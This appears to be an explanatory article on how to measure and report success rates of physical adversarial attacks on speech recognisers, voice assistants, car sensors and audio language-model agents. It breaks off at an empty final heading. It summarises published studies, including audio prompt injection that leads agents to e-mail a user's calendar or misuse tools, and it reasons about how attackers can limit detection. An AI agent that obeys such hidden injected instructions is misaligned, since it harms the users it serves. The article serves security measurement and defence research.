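# Reporting success rates for physical adversarial attacks that vary from run to run

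## Why does the same attack work on one run and fail on the next?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning system misreads it. To a person it may seem almost ordinary, like a road sign with a few stickers or a song with a faint hiss. In a physical adversarial attack, the altered input reaches the system's microphone, camera or other sensor through a loudspeaker, a printed object or a beam of light. Researchers have tried such attacks on voice assistants, some of which can unlock doors and place orders, and on the cameras and laser scanners of self-driving cars. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The rate needs care because a sound that works once may fail when played from the same loudspeaker a minute later.

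In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to cause any wrong output, while in a targeted attack they try to cause a particular one. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, drew this distinction for speech recognition and found untargeted attacks of little interest there, because an error such as writing "test sentense" for "test sentence" hardly helps an attacker.

Attacks also differ in how they reach the system. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, call an attack digital if the attacker gives a file directly to the software, and physical if the signal has to pass through the sensor. Physical attacks are also called over-the-air attacks. A run is one delivery of an attack to its target under stated conditions, which for audio means one play.

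In an early test, Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of speech, and chose ten wrong target phrases for each. They attacked DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, and counted a success only if the transcript matched the target phrase exactly. The altered recordings succeeded 100% of the time as files but stopped working when played aloud and recorded again, though the paper gives no count of the plays. Adding faint random noise to the files also destroyed the target transcript, even though the noise was too weak to disturb the recognition of normal recordings. This suggests why playback failed, since a successful file shows only that one exact sequence of numbers produces the target phrase, and a loudspeaker and microphone never reproduce that sequence exactly.

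### From loudspeaker to transcript

The attack audio first changes at the loudspeaker, which reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others and cannot follow every abrupt jump in the signal. Computed attack audio often contains large spikes, which Chen and colleagues describe as extremely hard for a loudspeaker to reproduce accurately. In 2021 they knew of no systematic study of how much this error weakens an attack.

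Then comes the room. Sound reaches the microphone along the direct path and also by way of walls, ceiling and furniture, so the microphone receives many overlapping copies, each with its own delay and strength. A room impulse response is the list of those delays and strengths. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, use it to model the passage through the room as a convolution. If x(n) is sample number n of the original sound and h(k) is the strength with which sound arrives k samples late, the received sound is

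y(n) = h(0)·x(n) + h(1)·x(n−1) + h(2)·x(n−2) + …

and so on to the end of the response. For a recording with 16,000 samples per second, a reflection whose path is 3.4 metres longer than the direct one arrives about 10 milliseconds late and so adds to the received sound with a shift of 160 samples. The values of h depend on the size of the room, its surfaces, the furniture and the people in it, and Schönherr and colleagues consider an exact response practically impossible to predict.

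*State-Space Estimation of Spatially Dynamic Room Impulse Responses* (2024) defines an impulse response for one source position and one microphone position, so moving either one changes the response. *Signed Wasserstein distance for room impulse response comparison* (2026) adds that a small change in geometry, position or the speed of sound changes the strengths and arrival times of the reflections together. Reverberation time, written T60, is a common one-number summary of a room. It is the time sound takes to fall by 60 decibels, or to a thousandth of its original pressure. With a T60 of 0.42 seconds, the tail of one syllable is still dying away while the next ones arrive.

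Background noise mixes with the sound before it reaches the microphone, which adds noise of its own. The microphone's electronics filter and amplify the signal, then turn it into numbers by sampling and rounding. Software may remove more noise and cut out silent stretches. The recogniser then divides the recording into short frames, often around 20 milliseconds long, computes the frequency content of each, and produces a transcript from the result.

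Not all of these steps can explain a difference between two plays in the same room. Convolution with a fixed impulse response distorts the sound in the same way every time, so if nothing else varied, an attack that survived the room once would always survive it. Prawda (2025), in *Sensitivity of Room Impulse Responses in Changing Acoustic Environment*, compared repeated measurements of room responses on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (uncorrelated). In a laboratory with 55 adjustable wall panels, repeated measurements with the panels untouched differed by 0.0002 because of moving air and small changes in temperature. Rearranging the panels, while keeping the same number of absorbing ones, raised the difference to 0.096, nearly 500 times as large. In another room, a person standing between the loudspeaker and microphone raised the value close to 1 in some frequency bands. However, the bands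 Prawda singles out lie at 10 kilohertz and above, and a recogniser that takes 16,000 samples per second receives nothing above 8 kilohertz.

Prawda measured rooms but played no attacks in them, so the factor of 500 does not apply to success rates. Her figures still suggest that in an empty, undisturbed room, air is a minor cause of failure, and noise and timing are more likely causes. Even a very small change may matter to a fragile adversarial example, because Carlini and Wagner needed little noise to break theirs.

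### How a few milliseconds can undo an attack

Timing matters because the speech recogniser divides audio into frames. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) isolated this effect without using a loudspeaker. They took four examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method, added up to 800 samples (a twentieth of a second) of digital silence to the start of each, and fed the files to DeepSpeech. For each length of silence, they recorded the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the transcript into the target phrase. The distance was zero without added silence but rose to as much as 30 with it, for phrases of 22 to 51 characters.

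DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, or 50 times per second at 16,000 samples per second. A delay of 160 samples therefore moves every boundary by half a step. Each frame now holds the end of one old stretch of sound and the beginning of the next, so the recogniser computes different frequency content from it. The sound itself is unchanged, but it is no longer divided in the way the attacker fitted the alteration to. A delay of exactly 320 or 640 samples restores the original division. Dörr and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in examples that another team had made for Lingvo, a recogniser with a step of 512 samples, where the edit distance followed a 512-sample cycle.

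Nobody controls this delay over the air. An offset of one sample corresponds to 2.1 centimetres of distance between loudspeaker and microphone, or to 62.5 microseconds of delay in starting the playback. In a fixed setup the distance is constant, but the recording and playback are not synchronised to within a fraction of a millisecond, so each run lands on a more or less arbitrary one of the 320 possible alignments. An attack that works at 80 of them will succeed on about a quarter of its runs, even with a perfect loudspeaker in a silent room.

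Newer recognisers such as Wav2Vec2 have the same weakness. Wav2Vec2 also splits its input into windows, and Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, notes that an attacker cannot guarantee how these will align with the signal. One of Protopopov's signals, made to allow for random time shifts, worked on four of ten plays, while its counterpart without that allowance worked on one of ten. This fits the explanation, but one signal of each kind, played ten times, is weak evidence.

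Alignment explains only part of the failure. Dörr and colleagues then made examples that the offset barely affected when tested as files. They played them in a furnished home with the loudspeaker and microphone 10 centimetres apart, recording each file twenty times. The average edit distance fell for all four phrases, by 0.3 to 10.4 characters, but remained between 17.6 and 29.6. Unaltered speech recordings played through the same equipment also came back with 15 to 24 characters wrong on average, so some of the failure in that room was due to DeepSpeech and would have occurred without an attack.

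A baseline is what the system does in the same conditions with no attack, or with a harmless substitute. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an indoor test of an attack using 100 English utterances, a loudspeaker and smartphones. The word error rate, here the share of words the recogniser got wrong, was 7.45% for clean playback and 78.23% for the attack. Because the baseline was so low, the channel alone cannot explain the errors under attack.

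### Cameras and lidar

Attacks on vehicle sensors face similar obstacles. A printer cannot reproduce every colour that an attacker computes, just as a loudspeaker cannot reproduce every spike. Chen and colleagues consider the loss between object and camera negligible in many cases; viewpoint, distance, lighting and weather matter more. Motion makes these harder to control. In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that a printed patch stays the same while a moving car's view of it keeps changing. Random noise in the camera's sensor also changes every image slightly.

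Lidar measures distance by timing the return of its laser pulses. An attacker can fire pulses that imitate these returns, but the effect depends on precise timing, the angle and the distance to the vehicle. Fog, heavy rain and snow degrade both the sensor and the attack.

Playing a voice command normally produces one transcript, but a car passing a patch takes many images of it, so a vehicle attack can succeed and fail within the same run. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish errors that appear in a single image, errors that appear in several images but not consistently, and errors that appear in every image.

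### Three kinds of variation

A success rate below 100% can arise in several ways, which call for different experiments.

Run-to-run variation is the variation that remains when the signal, equipment and room stay the same. In a simple example, Protopopov played eight attack signals ten times each through a portable loudspeaker to a laptop's built-in microphone, and counted a play as a success only if the transcript matched exactly. Five signals never worked, and the other three worked on one, two and four of their ten plays. For the signal that worked four times, the average word error rate over all ten plays was 0.09. The four successes had no errors, so the six failures must have averaged 0.15, or roughly one wrong word in seven. The recordings probably differed only a little from play to play, and requiring an exact match turned those small differences into success or failure.

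Signal-to-signal variation appears when the setup stays the same and the attack signal changes. Schönherr and colleagues computed 20 signals for Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, and played each usable one five times in a laboratory with a T60 of 0.42 seconds. Five of the 20 achieved a perfect transcript. The room and the positions of the equipment were the same for all of them, so much of the difference presumably lay in the signals: in how long the target phrase was, for instance, or in what the original recording contained. (Whether a signal must work once or every time to count is a separate choice.)

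Results vary between setups when the room, device, distance or team changes. In the same laboratory, successes fell from five of 20 to none when the experimenters raised the reverberation time to 0.65 seconds.

Metrology, the science of measurement, has established terms for two of these. The third edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines them in separate entries. JCGM's *measurement precision* defines precision as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements on the same or similar objects under specified conditions. *Measurement repeatability* defines repeatability as precision under repeatability conditions, which *repeatability condition of measurement* lists as the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. *Measurement reproducibility*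 defines reproducibility as precision when conditions such as location, operators and measuring system change. JCGM adds that a specification should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee decided in January 2026 to put a draft of the fourth edition to a six-month vote.

Repeatability concerns variation between runs on the same setup, and reproducibility concerns variation between setups. Protopopov's best signal had poor repeatability. If its true success rate is 40% and the runs are independent, two plays in a row will have the same outcome 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), compared with 50% for two coin tosses. The experiment provides no evidence about reproducibility because it used only one loudspeaker and one microphone.

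Neither term covers variation between signals. Signals with different target phrases are different objects, so a spread in their results is not a fault of the measurement. An overall success rate can still obscure this variation. For example, a 25% success rate over all plays of 20 signals could mean that five signals work every time and 15 never do, or that each signal works on one play in four. Replaying a failed signal gains an attacker nothing in the first case, but a few more plays will probably succeed in the second.

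## What counts as success when an attack on speech recognition is played aloud?

The success rate of an attack on speech recognition depends on how the experimenters judge whether a run succeeded and on whether they count runs, attack signals or target commands. Both choices can change the rate a great deal, and researchers do not always state them.

### Judging a single run

The strictest common rule is the exact match, which Carlini and Wagner used in 2018 and Protopopov still used in 2026. It suits the attacker's goal, since half a command usually achieves nothing. However, it treats a transcript with one wrong word the same as complete gibberish.

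Researchers who want that distinction also calculate a word error rate. Schönherr and colleagues define it as

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

where N is the number of words in the target phrase, and S, D and I are the numbers of words that the recogniser replaced, left out and added. If the target is "open the door" and the transcript is "open a door please", there is one replacement and one addition, so the word error rate is 2/3, or 67%. A perfect transcript has a rate of 0%, and a long, wrong one can exceed 100%. The edit distance that Dörr and colleagues used in their timing tests is a similar count made on characters. They did not divide it by the length of the phrase, so a distance of 4 could be a slip in a long sentence or the ruin of a short command.

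In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid spoken commands in songs, played the songs to an iPhone 1.5 metres away in a meeting room, and passed the recordings to Kaldi. They measured success differently, as the share of a command's words that the recogniser got right. They give this definition for tests with files and do not repeat it for the songs they played aloud, but one result suggests that they used it throughout. On iFLYTEK's transcription service, the command "airplane mode on" had a success rate of 66%, which matches two correct words out of three.

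An online demonstration by the same team shows how much this choice affects the result. It lists the transcripts from ten plays of one song and reports a success rate of "almost 100%". The hidden command has twelve words: "okay google call" and nine digits. Eight of the ten transcripts match it exactly. The ninth has "decay" instead of "okay". The tenth has "called" instead of "call", an extra word "cupid" after it, and "when" instead of "one" for one of the digits. In total, the transcripts contain four errors against 120 target words.

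| Measure | Result for the same ten plays |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 8 of 10 plays (80%) |
| Word error rate | 4 errors per 120 words (3.3%) |
| Command words recognised | 117 of 120 (97.5%) |

The last figure leaves out "cupid" because an added word does not replace a correct one. "Almost 100%" describes this figure well, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that nearly every play worked. The exact match is the better guide for this command, because "decay google" would probably not wake a Google device and the tenth transcript is missing a digit of the phone number. A word error rate counts all words equally, whether or not the command depends on them.

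The introduction to *CommanderSong* gives a success rate of 96% for songs played aloud. This is the highest of six results from two commands and three loudspeakers, which average 78% and go as low as 60%. The team does not state how many plays each result is based on. If the 96% came from ten plays of the twelve-word command, five of the 120 words were wrong. Those errors could all have been in one transcript or spread across five, so between five and nine of the ten transcripts could have been entirely correct.

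### When the device acts on the command

Commercial voice assistants often give experimenters no transcript to check, but experimenters can see how the device responds. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo, and counted a play as successful if the device responded as it would to a person speaking the command. For example, the light had to go off after "Echo, turn off the light".

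Counting an attack as successful when the device carries out the command is in one way stricter than requiring a transcript match, because the device must also recognise the wake word. It can also be more lenient, because a device may act on a command it has heard imperfectly. *Devil's Whisper* reports working signals for only four of ten commands on Amazon's online transcription service, but for all ten on the Echo. It suggests that the two products use different models, or that the Echo accepts a command on weaker evidence. The online service also failed to recognise some of the commands in plain synthetic speech.

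In the same study, the team played songs made with the older *CommanderSong* method to the four assistants, ten times for each of eight commands. None of the 80 plays triggered the intended command. Some songs were recognized as "Hey Google" and woke the device, and occasionally a device that was already awake recognized part of a command. Counting correct words, as in 2018, would have given those plays scores above zero. Synthetic speech without a song worked on all 80 plays, so the devices and the room cannot explain the failures.

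### Runs, signals and commands

Once researchers have defined success for a single play, they can summarize the results in several ways. The per-run rate is the share of plays that succeed. The per-example rate is the share of attack signals that meet some standard, such as working at least once. The per-command rate is the share of target commands for which the attacker found at least one working signal.

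In Protopopov's experiment, which played each of eight signals ten times, the success rate depends on what is counted. Seven of the 80 plays succeeded, a per-run rate of 9%. Three of the eight signals worked at least once, a per-example rate of 38%. If all eight carried the same command, the per-command rate is 100%, because that command succeeded at least once. Protopopov avoids this problem by reporting each signal separately. The pooled 9% would not be a fair figure for the attack anyway, because he deliberately left out part of the method when making six of the signals.

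*Devil's Whisper* reports its main success rate per command. The team chose ten commands for each of the four assistants and ten for IBM's transcription service. No device existed for the IBM service, so they played the signals aloud, recorded them with a phone and submitted the recordings. A command counted as a success if at least one signal triggered it two or more times in no more than 30 plays. By this standard, 49 of the 50 commands (98%) succeeded. The exception was a command to set an alarm on Google Home. Without the IBM tests, 39 of 40 commands succeeded on actual devices.

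The team also published how many of 30 plays succeeded for each of the 49 commands. According to their summary, 38 of the 50 commands (76%) had a success rate of over one third, although two of these succeeded on exactly ten plays. Other thresholds give very different results:

| Successes required in 30 plays | Commands that qualify, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| At least 2 | 49 (98%) |
| At least 10 | 38 (76%) |
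| At least 15 | 29 (58%) |
| At least 27 | 4 (8%) |
| All 30 | 1 (2%) |

The command that worked every time was "Echo, what is the weather?". At the other extreme, a sentence about business partnerships succeeded against IBM's service on two of 30 plays. Each counts as one of the 49 successes.

Over all 49 commands, 787 of 1,470 plays succeeded, a per-run rate of 54%. Counting by run instead of by command changes which target looks most vulnerable. Google Home has the lowest per-command rate, nine of ten, but the highest per-run rate, 69%. Google Assistant has the lowest per-run rate, 40%, even though all ten of its commands count as successes. Adding 30 failed plays for the missing alarm command would lower Google Home's per-run rate to 62%, still the highest of the five targets.

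These results also depend on which signals the team chose to play. For every target except the Echo, they first submitted the signals to the matching online service and kept those that it recognised with a confidence of at least 0.6. Real attackers could do the same, so this screening is reasonable in a study of what attackers can achieve. But the 54% applies only to signals that passed the screening, and the team does not report how many failed, so readers cannot calculate a rate for all the signals generated.

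The signal for "turn on the WiFi" did not work on the iPhone SE that ran Google Assistant for the other nine commands, so they switched to an iPhone 8 and a different loudspeaker. The signal then worked on 12 of 30 plays, and they counted the command as a success. If they had kept the same phone, the result for Google Assistant would have been nine of ten commands.

A per-run success rate therefore applies to a signal in a particular setup. In July 2019, the team's signal for "play music" worked on 3 of 10 plays on Google Home. In October, 28 of 30 plays succeeded with a different loudspeaker and a signal that may have been the same one, since it distorted the song by almost exactly the same amount.

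### Five plays per signal, but how many must work?

Schönherr and colleagues played each of 20 signals per setting five times and reported how many signals Kaldi could transcribe with a word error rate of 0%. They do not say how many of the five plays had to be perfect. The phrase "could be transcribed" suggests that one was enough, which would fit their view that an attacker needs only one successful example.

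The omission leaves a wide range of possible per-run rates. In the best result, 5 of 20 signals succeeded, with each signal played five times. If one perfect play was enough, between 5 and 25 of the 100 plays were perfect. If all five had to be perfect, between 25 and 85 were, because each of the other 15 signals could have worked up to four times.

These ranges assume that the team played all 20 signals, but it sometimes left out signals that clipped, meaning that their values exceeded the largest that an audio file can hold. The published success rates still use 20 as the denominator, and the team does not report how many signals it left out. That denominator is sensible for measuring how often the method produces a usable attack, since a signal that nobody can play is a failure, but it is too large for measuring how often playable signals work in a room. If four signals had clipped, for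 instance, 5 of 20 (25%) would become 5 of 16 (31%). The word error rates come from recordings, so they cover only the signals that the team played and may describe a different set of signals from the success rates.

The team tested three versions of the attack, which computed the signals using a simulated echo 512, 1,024 or 8,192 samples long. They then changed the reverberation time of the laboratory. Each cell below gives the word error rate, followed by the number of successful signals out of 20.

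| Reverberation time | 512 samples | 1,024 samples | 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 42.2%, 5 | 34.9%, 5 | 33.3%, 2 |
| 0.51 seconds | 68.9%, 1 | 56.4%, 2 | 42.0%, 2 |
| 0.65 seconds | 91.6%, 0 | 88.0%, 0 | 68.7%, 2 |

In the top row, the version with 8,192 samples has a lower word error rate than the one with 512 (33.3% against 42.2%) but fewer successes (2 against 5). These results are compatible. If the team played all 20 signals and the successful ones were perfect every time, the 15 failed signals in the 512-sample version would have had an average word error rate of 56%, compared with 37% for the 18 failed signals in the 8,192-sample version. The 512-sample version produced more perfect signals but also more bad ones, and many of the 8,192-sample version's failures were near misses. Clipping may also have contributed, since the 8,192-sample version added more noise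 to the recordings and so may have lost more signals before playback. The difference of three successes could also be due to chance.

As the room becomes more reverberant, the word error rate in the right-hand column rises from 33.3% to 68.7%, but the number of successes stays at two.

The choice of measure also affects one of the paper's conclusions. Schönherr and colleagues compared generic signals, which they computed without knowledge of the room, with signals that they adapted to the laboratory. They made both kinds from recordings of speech, music and birdsong, and concluded that the generic signals clearly did better. By word error rate, this is true for all three types of recording. For birdsong, for example, the rate was 71.7% for the generic signals and 84.5% for the adapted ones. But they count only a word error rate of 0% as success in a real attack, and by that rule the two kinds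 tied, with 6 successes out of 60 each. The generic signals succeeded five times with speech, once with music and never with birdsong, while the adapted ones succeeded twice with each.

Word error rates are still useful for comparing attacks that never succeed. Five of Protopopov's signals never worked, and their word error rates ranged from 0.44 to 0.87. He also calculated a phoneme error rate, a similar measure for individual sounds. Two of the five signals had similar word error rates, 0.83 and 0.86, but their phoneme error rates were 0.55 and 0.94, which means about half of the sounds were wrong for the first signal and nearly all of them for the second. Someone trying to improve the attack would want to know that, even though neither signal was of any use to an attacker.

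### Language models that listen and act

Newer voice assistants run on audio language models, which take in speech and generate a reply. Some can also use tools such as e-mail or web search. An attacker may care less about which words these systems recognize than about what they do.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, measured both the share of trials in which the target text appeared word for word in the model's output and the share in which the intended misbehaviour took place. They supplied their audio as files or through an online interface, not through a loudspeaker, but the same question of definition arises in a room. When they tried to make Voxtral-Mini look up the user's calendar and e-mail the contents, the target text appeared in 89% of trials but the whole action succeeded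 in only 59%. The model often asked the user for confirmation before sending the e-mail. In a few other tests the action rate was a point or two higher than the text rate, so a model can carry out the instruction without reproducing the exact text.

The tests on commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral also used trials selected in advance, much as *Devil's Whisper* had done. For each type of misbehaviour, the researchers took 50 trials that had already succeeded on a model they ran themselves. Tool misuse then succeeded in 41% to 65% of cases, depending on the agent. These figures measure how often a working attack carries over to a commercial product, and the success rate for untested audio would presumably be lower.

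Measuring success also requires deciding whether an agent's action is the one the attacker wanted. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed hidden instructions into a user's speech and gave the resulting audio to eleven agents with simulated tools. Another language model, Qwen-Max, helped to judge from each agent's replies and tool calls whether it had followed the hidden instruction. The team warns that such a judge can be biased. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with an average success rate of 69% across ten types of attack and a range of 16% to 92%.

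They define success as the agent carrying out the attacker's instruction "instead of the user's original purpose". But under attack, Gemini 3 Pro completed the user's own task in 41% of trials. That rate and the attack success rate add up to 110%, so in at least a tenth of the trials the agent must have done both, and the judge still counted the attack as a success. This is reasonable, because completing the user's task does little to make up for sending their money to a stranger, but it doesn't match the definition.

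Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, at 27%, but when Liu and colleagues ran the agents without an attack, it completed only 42% of ordinary tasks. It may seem resistant only because it often fails to carry out instructions, whoever gives them. For one attack played aloud, with the hidden instruction in a foreign language, Liu and colleagues give a single mark of success or failure for each model at each distance from 2 to 5 metres, so a reader cannot tell whether a second play would have had the same result.

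### Chance inside the model

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same recording can produce different replies even when nothing in the room changes. When Chen, Wang and colleagues raised Voxtral-Mini's sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, above its default of 0.7, the attack succeeded less often, and its success rate for tool misuse fell fastest.

Generating several replies to one recording is much easier than playing an attack several times, and the resulting success rates are easy to confuse. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) played their attack from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to the model Qwen2-Audio. They generated replies with ten random seeds (the starting numbers for the model's random choices) and checked whether each reply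 contained the target text. The success rate was 0%, 70% or 100%, depending on how they had made the signal. They do not state how many times they played each signal. If they played it once, the 100% means that all ten replies to one recording contained the target text, which does not show whether the attack would work on a second play.

Their other results suggest that ten seeds provide much less information than ten plays. They altered the recorded attack by changing its sampling rate, removing noise or compressing it, and measured the success rate again. In all 16 settings, including those that left the recording unchanged, the replies to a given recording either all succeeded or all failed.

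Testing the same attack both as a file and over the air can help separate the effect of the room from that of the model. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) makes this comparison for attacks meant to draw forbidden answers from a model. One existing attack, which relies on ordinary spoken persuasion, did about as well over the air as through an online interface, so its failures were mostly due to the model. Another, which relies on computed changes to the sound, never worked over the air.

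Untargeted attacks need a different rule because there is no target text to check for. In tests with files, Sadasivan and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. They counted an attack as successful if the model's output had higher perplexity than for 99% of clean recordings, so about 1% of clean recordings would also count as successes. At the louder of two settings, the attack succeeded on 63% of the recordings, but random noise of similar strength met the same criterion on 17%. When they tested this attack in a room, they recorded 25 speech samples and generated four replies to each. This gave 100 replies, but the room could have made a difference only in the 25 recordings.

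## When is one success enough?

Many researchers count a speech attack as a full success if it works once or twice when the audio is played several times. They do this because they want to know what an attacker could achieve, and an attacker can often ignore the failures. Whether this is reasonable depends on how many tries the attacker gets, the consequences of a failed try and the purpose of the attack.

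### The case for a single success

In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr and colleagues assume that the attacker computes a batch of signals in advance and keeps the most robust. They argue that one signal with a perfect transcript after playback is enough, however badly the rest of the batch does. For this attacker, 2 working signals out of 20 is a good result, because the attacker loses little more than computing time on the bad ones. Fitting a command to ten seconds of audio took about 80 minutes with the shortest simulated echo and about four times as long with the longest. Computing 20 signals one after another would take between about 27 hours and four and a half days, and less if the attacker computed several at once.

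Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, make a similar case for signals that often fail. They hid three short phrases, such as "open the door", in two pieces of music. They played the results through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and over an FM radio, and had DeepSpeech transcribe the recordings. For each of the six combinations of phrase and music, they found one signal that worked on all ten plays by both routes, and a fainter one that worked on at least five of ten. They write that the fainter signals "can be a major threat when the attacker allows uncertainty".

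An attacker who accepts some failures can use a signal that is harder to hear. When Yakura and Sakuma hid "ok google" in a pop song, the signal that always worked altered the song with four times the power of the fainter signal, which worked on nine of ten plays through the loudspeaker and seven of ten over the radio. Together, the six fainter signals worked on 85 of 120 plays (71%). Yakura and Sakuma had picked them from hundreds of candidates based on their results, so the success rate might be lower on new plays.

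A single success is also enough to refute a claim that an attack is impossible. If a manufacturer claims that nobody can unlock a door by playing music to its voice assistant, one door unlocked this way refutes the claim, while a thousand failed attempts do not prove it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, states the general rule that people can observe that something is insecure but never that it is secure, because a successful attack may still come. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws a parallel with the philosophy of science and proposes that security claims, like scientific theories, should develop through counterexamples.

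Herley also points out that the claim that an attack will succeed some day is weak because no experiment can refute it, since the next attempt might always work. He also distinguishes what can happen from what will happen. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, although a computer could try every such password.

Security specialists often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Anderson illustrated this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) with a complex product in which the attacker finds one bug in a year, while the defender finds 100,000 in 10 million hours of testing. The defender has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug, which implies about a million bugs in all. The attacker benefits because there are so many flaws. A method that can compute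 a new attack signal in a few hours offers a similar advantage, because blocking one signal still leaves the attacker all the others.

Sound can also reach many targets at once. Yakura and Sakuma imagine an attacker who takes over the loudspeakers of a business complex and attacks every smartphone inside by playing the signal once. If a signal works on 5% of devices and reaches 1,000 of them, it will work on 50 on average, even if the attack tends to succeed or fail on many devices together. The radio test supports only part of this scenario, because it used one receiver in the same room.

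Reaching many devices may also expose the attack. According to Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, when a wake word is spoken on live television, Amazon's servers detect a peak of simultaneous activations with the same audio fingerprint and automatically signal the devices to stop.

### How repeated tries add up

If a signal works with probability p on each try, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

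any-of-k success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try succeeds with probability p = 1/3, the chance of five failures in five tries is (2/3)^5, or 13%, so the chance of at least one success is 87%. With eight tries, it is above 95%. Repetition can also help a weak signal considerably. In *Devil's Whisper*, the weakest command that counted as a success worked on two of 30 plays. If its true rate is one in 15, the chance of at least one success is about 50% in ten plays and 87% in 30.

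The formula assumes that p is the same everywhere, which is often false. Suppose an attack works on two thirds of plays in half of all rooms and never works in the other half. The average rate is still one third. Five plays have a 99.6% chance of producing at least one success in a room where the attack can work and no chance in the others, so they produce a success in only about 50% of rooms.

| Plays in the same room | p = 1/3 in every room | p = 2/3 in half the rooms, 0 in the rest |
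|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% |
| 5 | 87% | 50% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% |

For a given average success rate, repeated plays in one room are most likely to produce a success when all rooms are alike. When rooms differ, the attacker wastes extra plays in rooms where the first one works and in rooms where none will. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore gives the attacker's best case.

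The result changes if the attacker moves to a new room after each failure. Playing the attack once in each of five randomly chosen rooms gives an 87% chance of at least one success, because each new room offers an independent one-in-three chance. The average rate is therefore useful for a burglar who would accept any of five houses, but not for a stalker with one particular victim, because that victim's room may be one where the attack never works.

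The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether malicious instructions in text, such as an e-mail, could hijack an AI agent running a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had a 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. The figures would fit, for example, if attacks never succeeded in a fifth of the cases and succeeded on 71% of attempts in the rest.

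An attack's chance of success against a voice assistant can change even when the sound and the room stay the same. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo and found that it scores each sound from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the wake word. The device normally wakes at scores above 0.57, but the threshold drops to 0.43 while it is playing music or in a call. A sound that scores 0.5 would therefore fail every time on an idle Echo but wake one that is playing music.

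### What a failed try costs

Counting an attack as successful if any of k tries succeeds assumes that the failed tries have no consequences for the attacker. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, argues that although an intruder may need only one weak computer to get in, the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder. The more systems an intrusion touches, the more likely someone is to discover it.

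This objection is easy to add to the calculation. Suppose that the victim notices each failed try with probability q and then puts an end to the attack. On any try, the attack succeeds with probability p and ends in discovery with probability (1 − p)q. Otherwise the attacker tries again with the same odds. An attacker with unlimited time therefore succeeds before discovery with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

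If p = 1/3 and the victim notices one failure in five, the attack has a 71% chance of succeeding before the victim notices a failure. If failures always went unnoticed, the attacker could keep trying until success was practically certain. For a signal that works on one play in 15, the chance is only 26%, because weak signals need more tries and so give the victim more failures to notice.

How often a victim would notice a failed attempt depends on how it fails. On the Echo that Schönherr, Golla and colleagues examined, a sound that scores just below the threshold does not turn on the light or send any audio to Amazon. If the device wakes but Amazon's servers then reject the wake word, the light goes off after one or two seconds. A person in the room might miss that, and nobody would see it in an empty house.

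People may hear the attack. Yakura and Sakuma asked 25 people to listen to each of the six signals that had worked every time they were played. Between 32% and 56% of the listeners noticed something abnormal, depending on the signal, but most comments were about poor sound quality and nobody heard the hidden phrase. The researchers had asked these people to listen for oddities, so someone who hears fuzzy music in a café is less likely to suspect an attack. They might well turn the music off, though, if it has been repeated ten times.

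An attacker can also test signals at home, on a device of the same model, and play only the best one to the victim's device. This keeps failed tries from alerting anyone, but it works only if success at home predicts success in the victim's room.

### Choosing a signal for an unknown room

That prediction may be poor. Schönherr and colleagues also tested 20 signals outside their laboratory, in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office. With a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone, two signals worked in the lecture room, one in the meeting room and one in the office. With the path blocked, for instance by a table over the loudspeaker, one worked in the office and none in the other two rooms.

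They conclude that one signal is enough to cover a wide range of rooms. The counts do not establish this, because they do not show whether the signal that worked in the office was one of the two that worked in the lecture room. If it was not, an attacker who rehearsed in the lecture room would have chosen a signal that failed in the office.

The attacker could respond by playing the whole batch. In four of the six setups, at least one of the 20 signals worked, so someone who played them all would have had a fair chance without knowing which was best. In the other two setups, every signal failed each time it was played. One round takes a little over three minutes at ten seconds per signal. But Schönherr and colleagues played each signal five times, and repeating that in the victim's room would take about 17 minutes. Most of the attempts would fail, and the victim could notice them.

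### Successes without an attack

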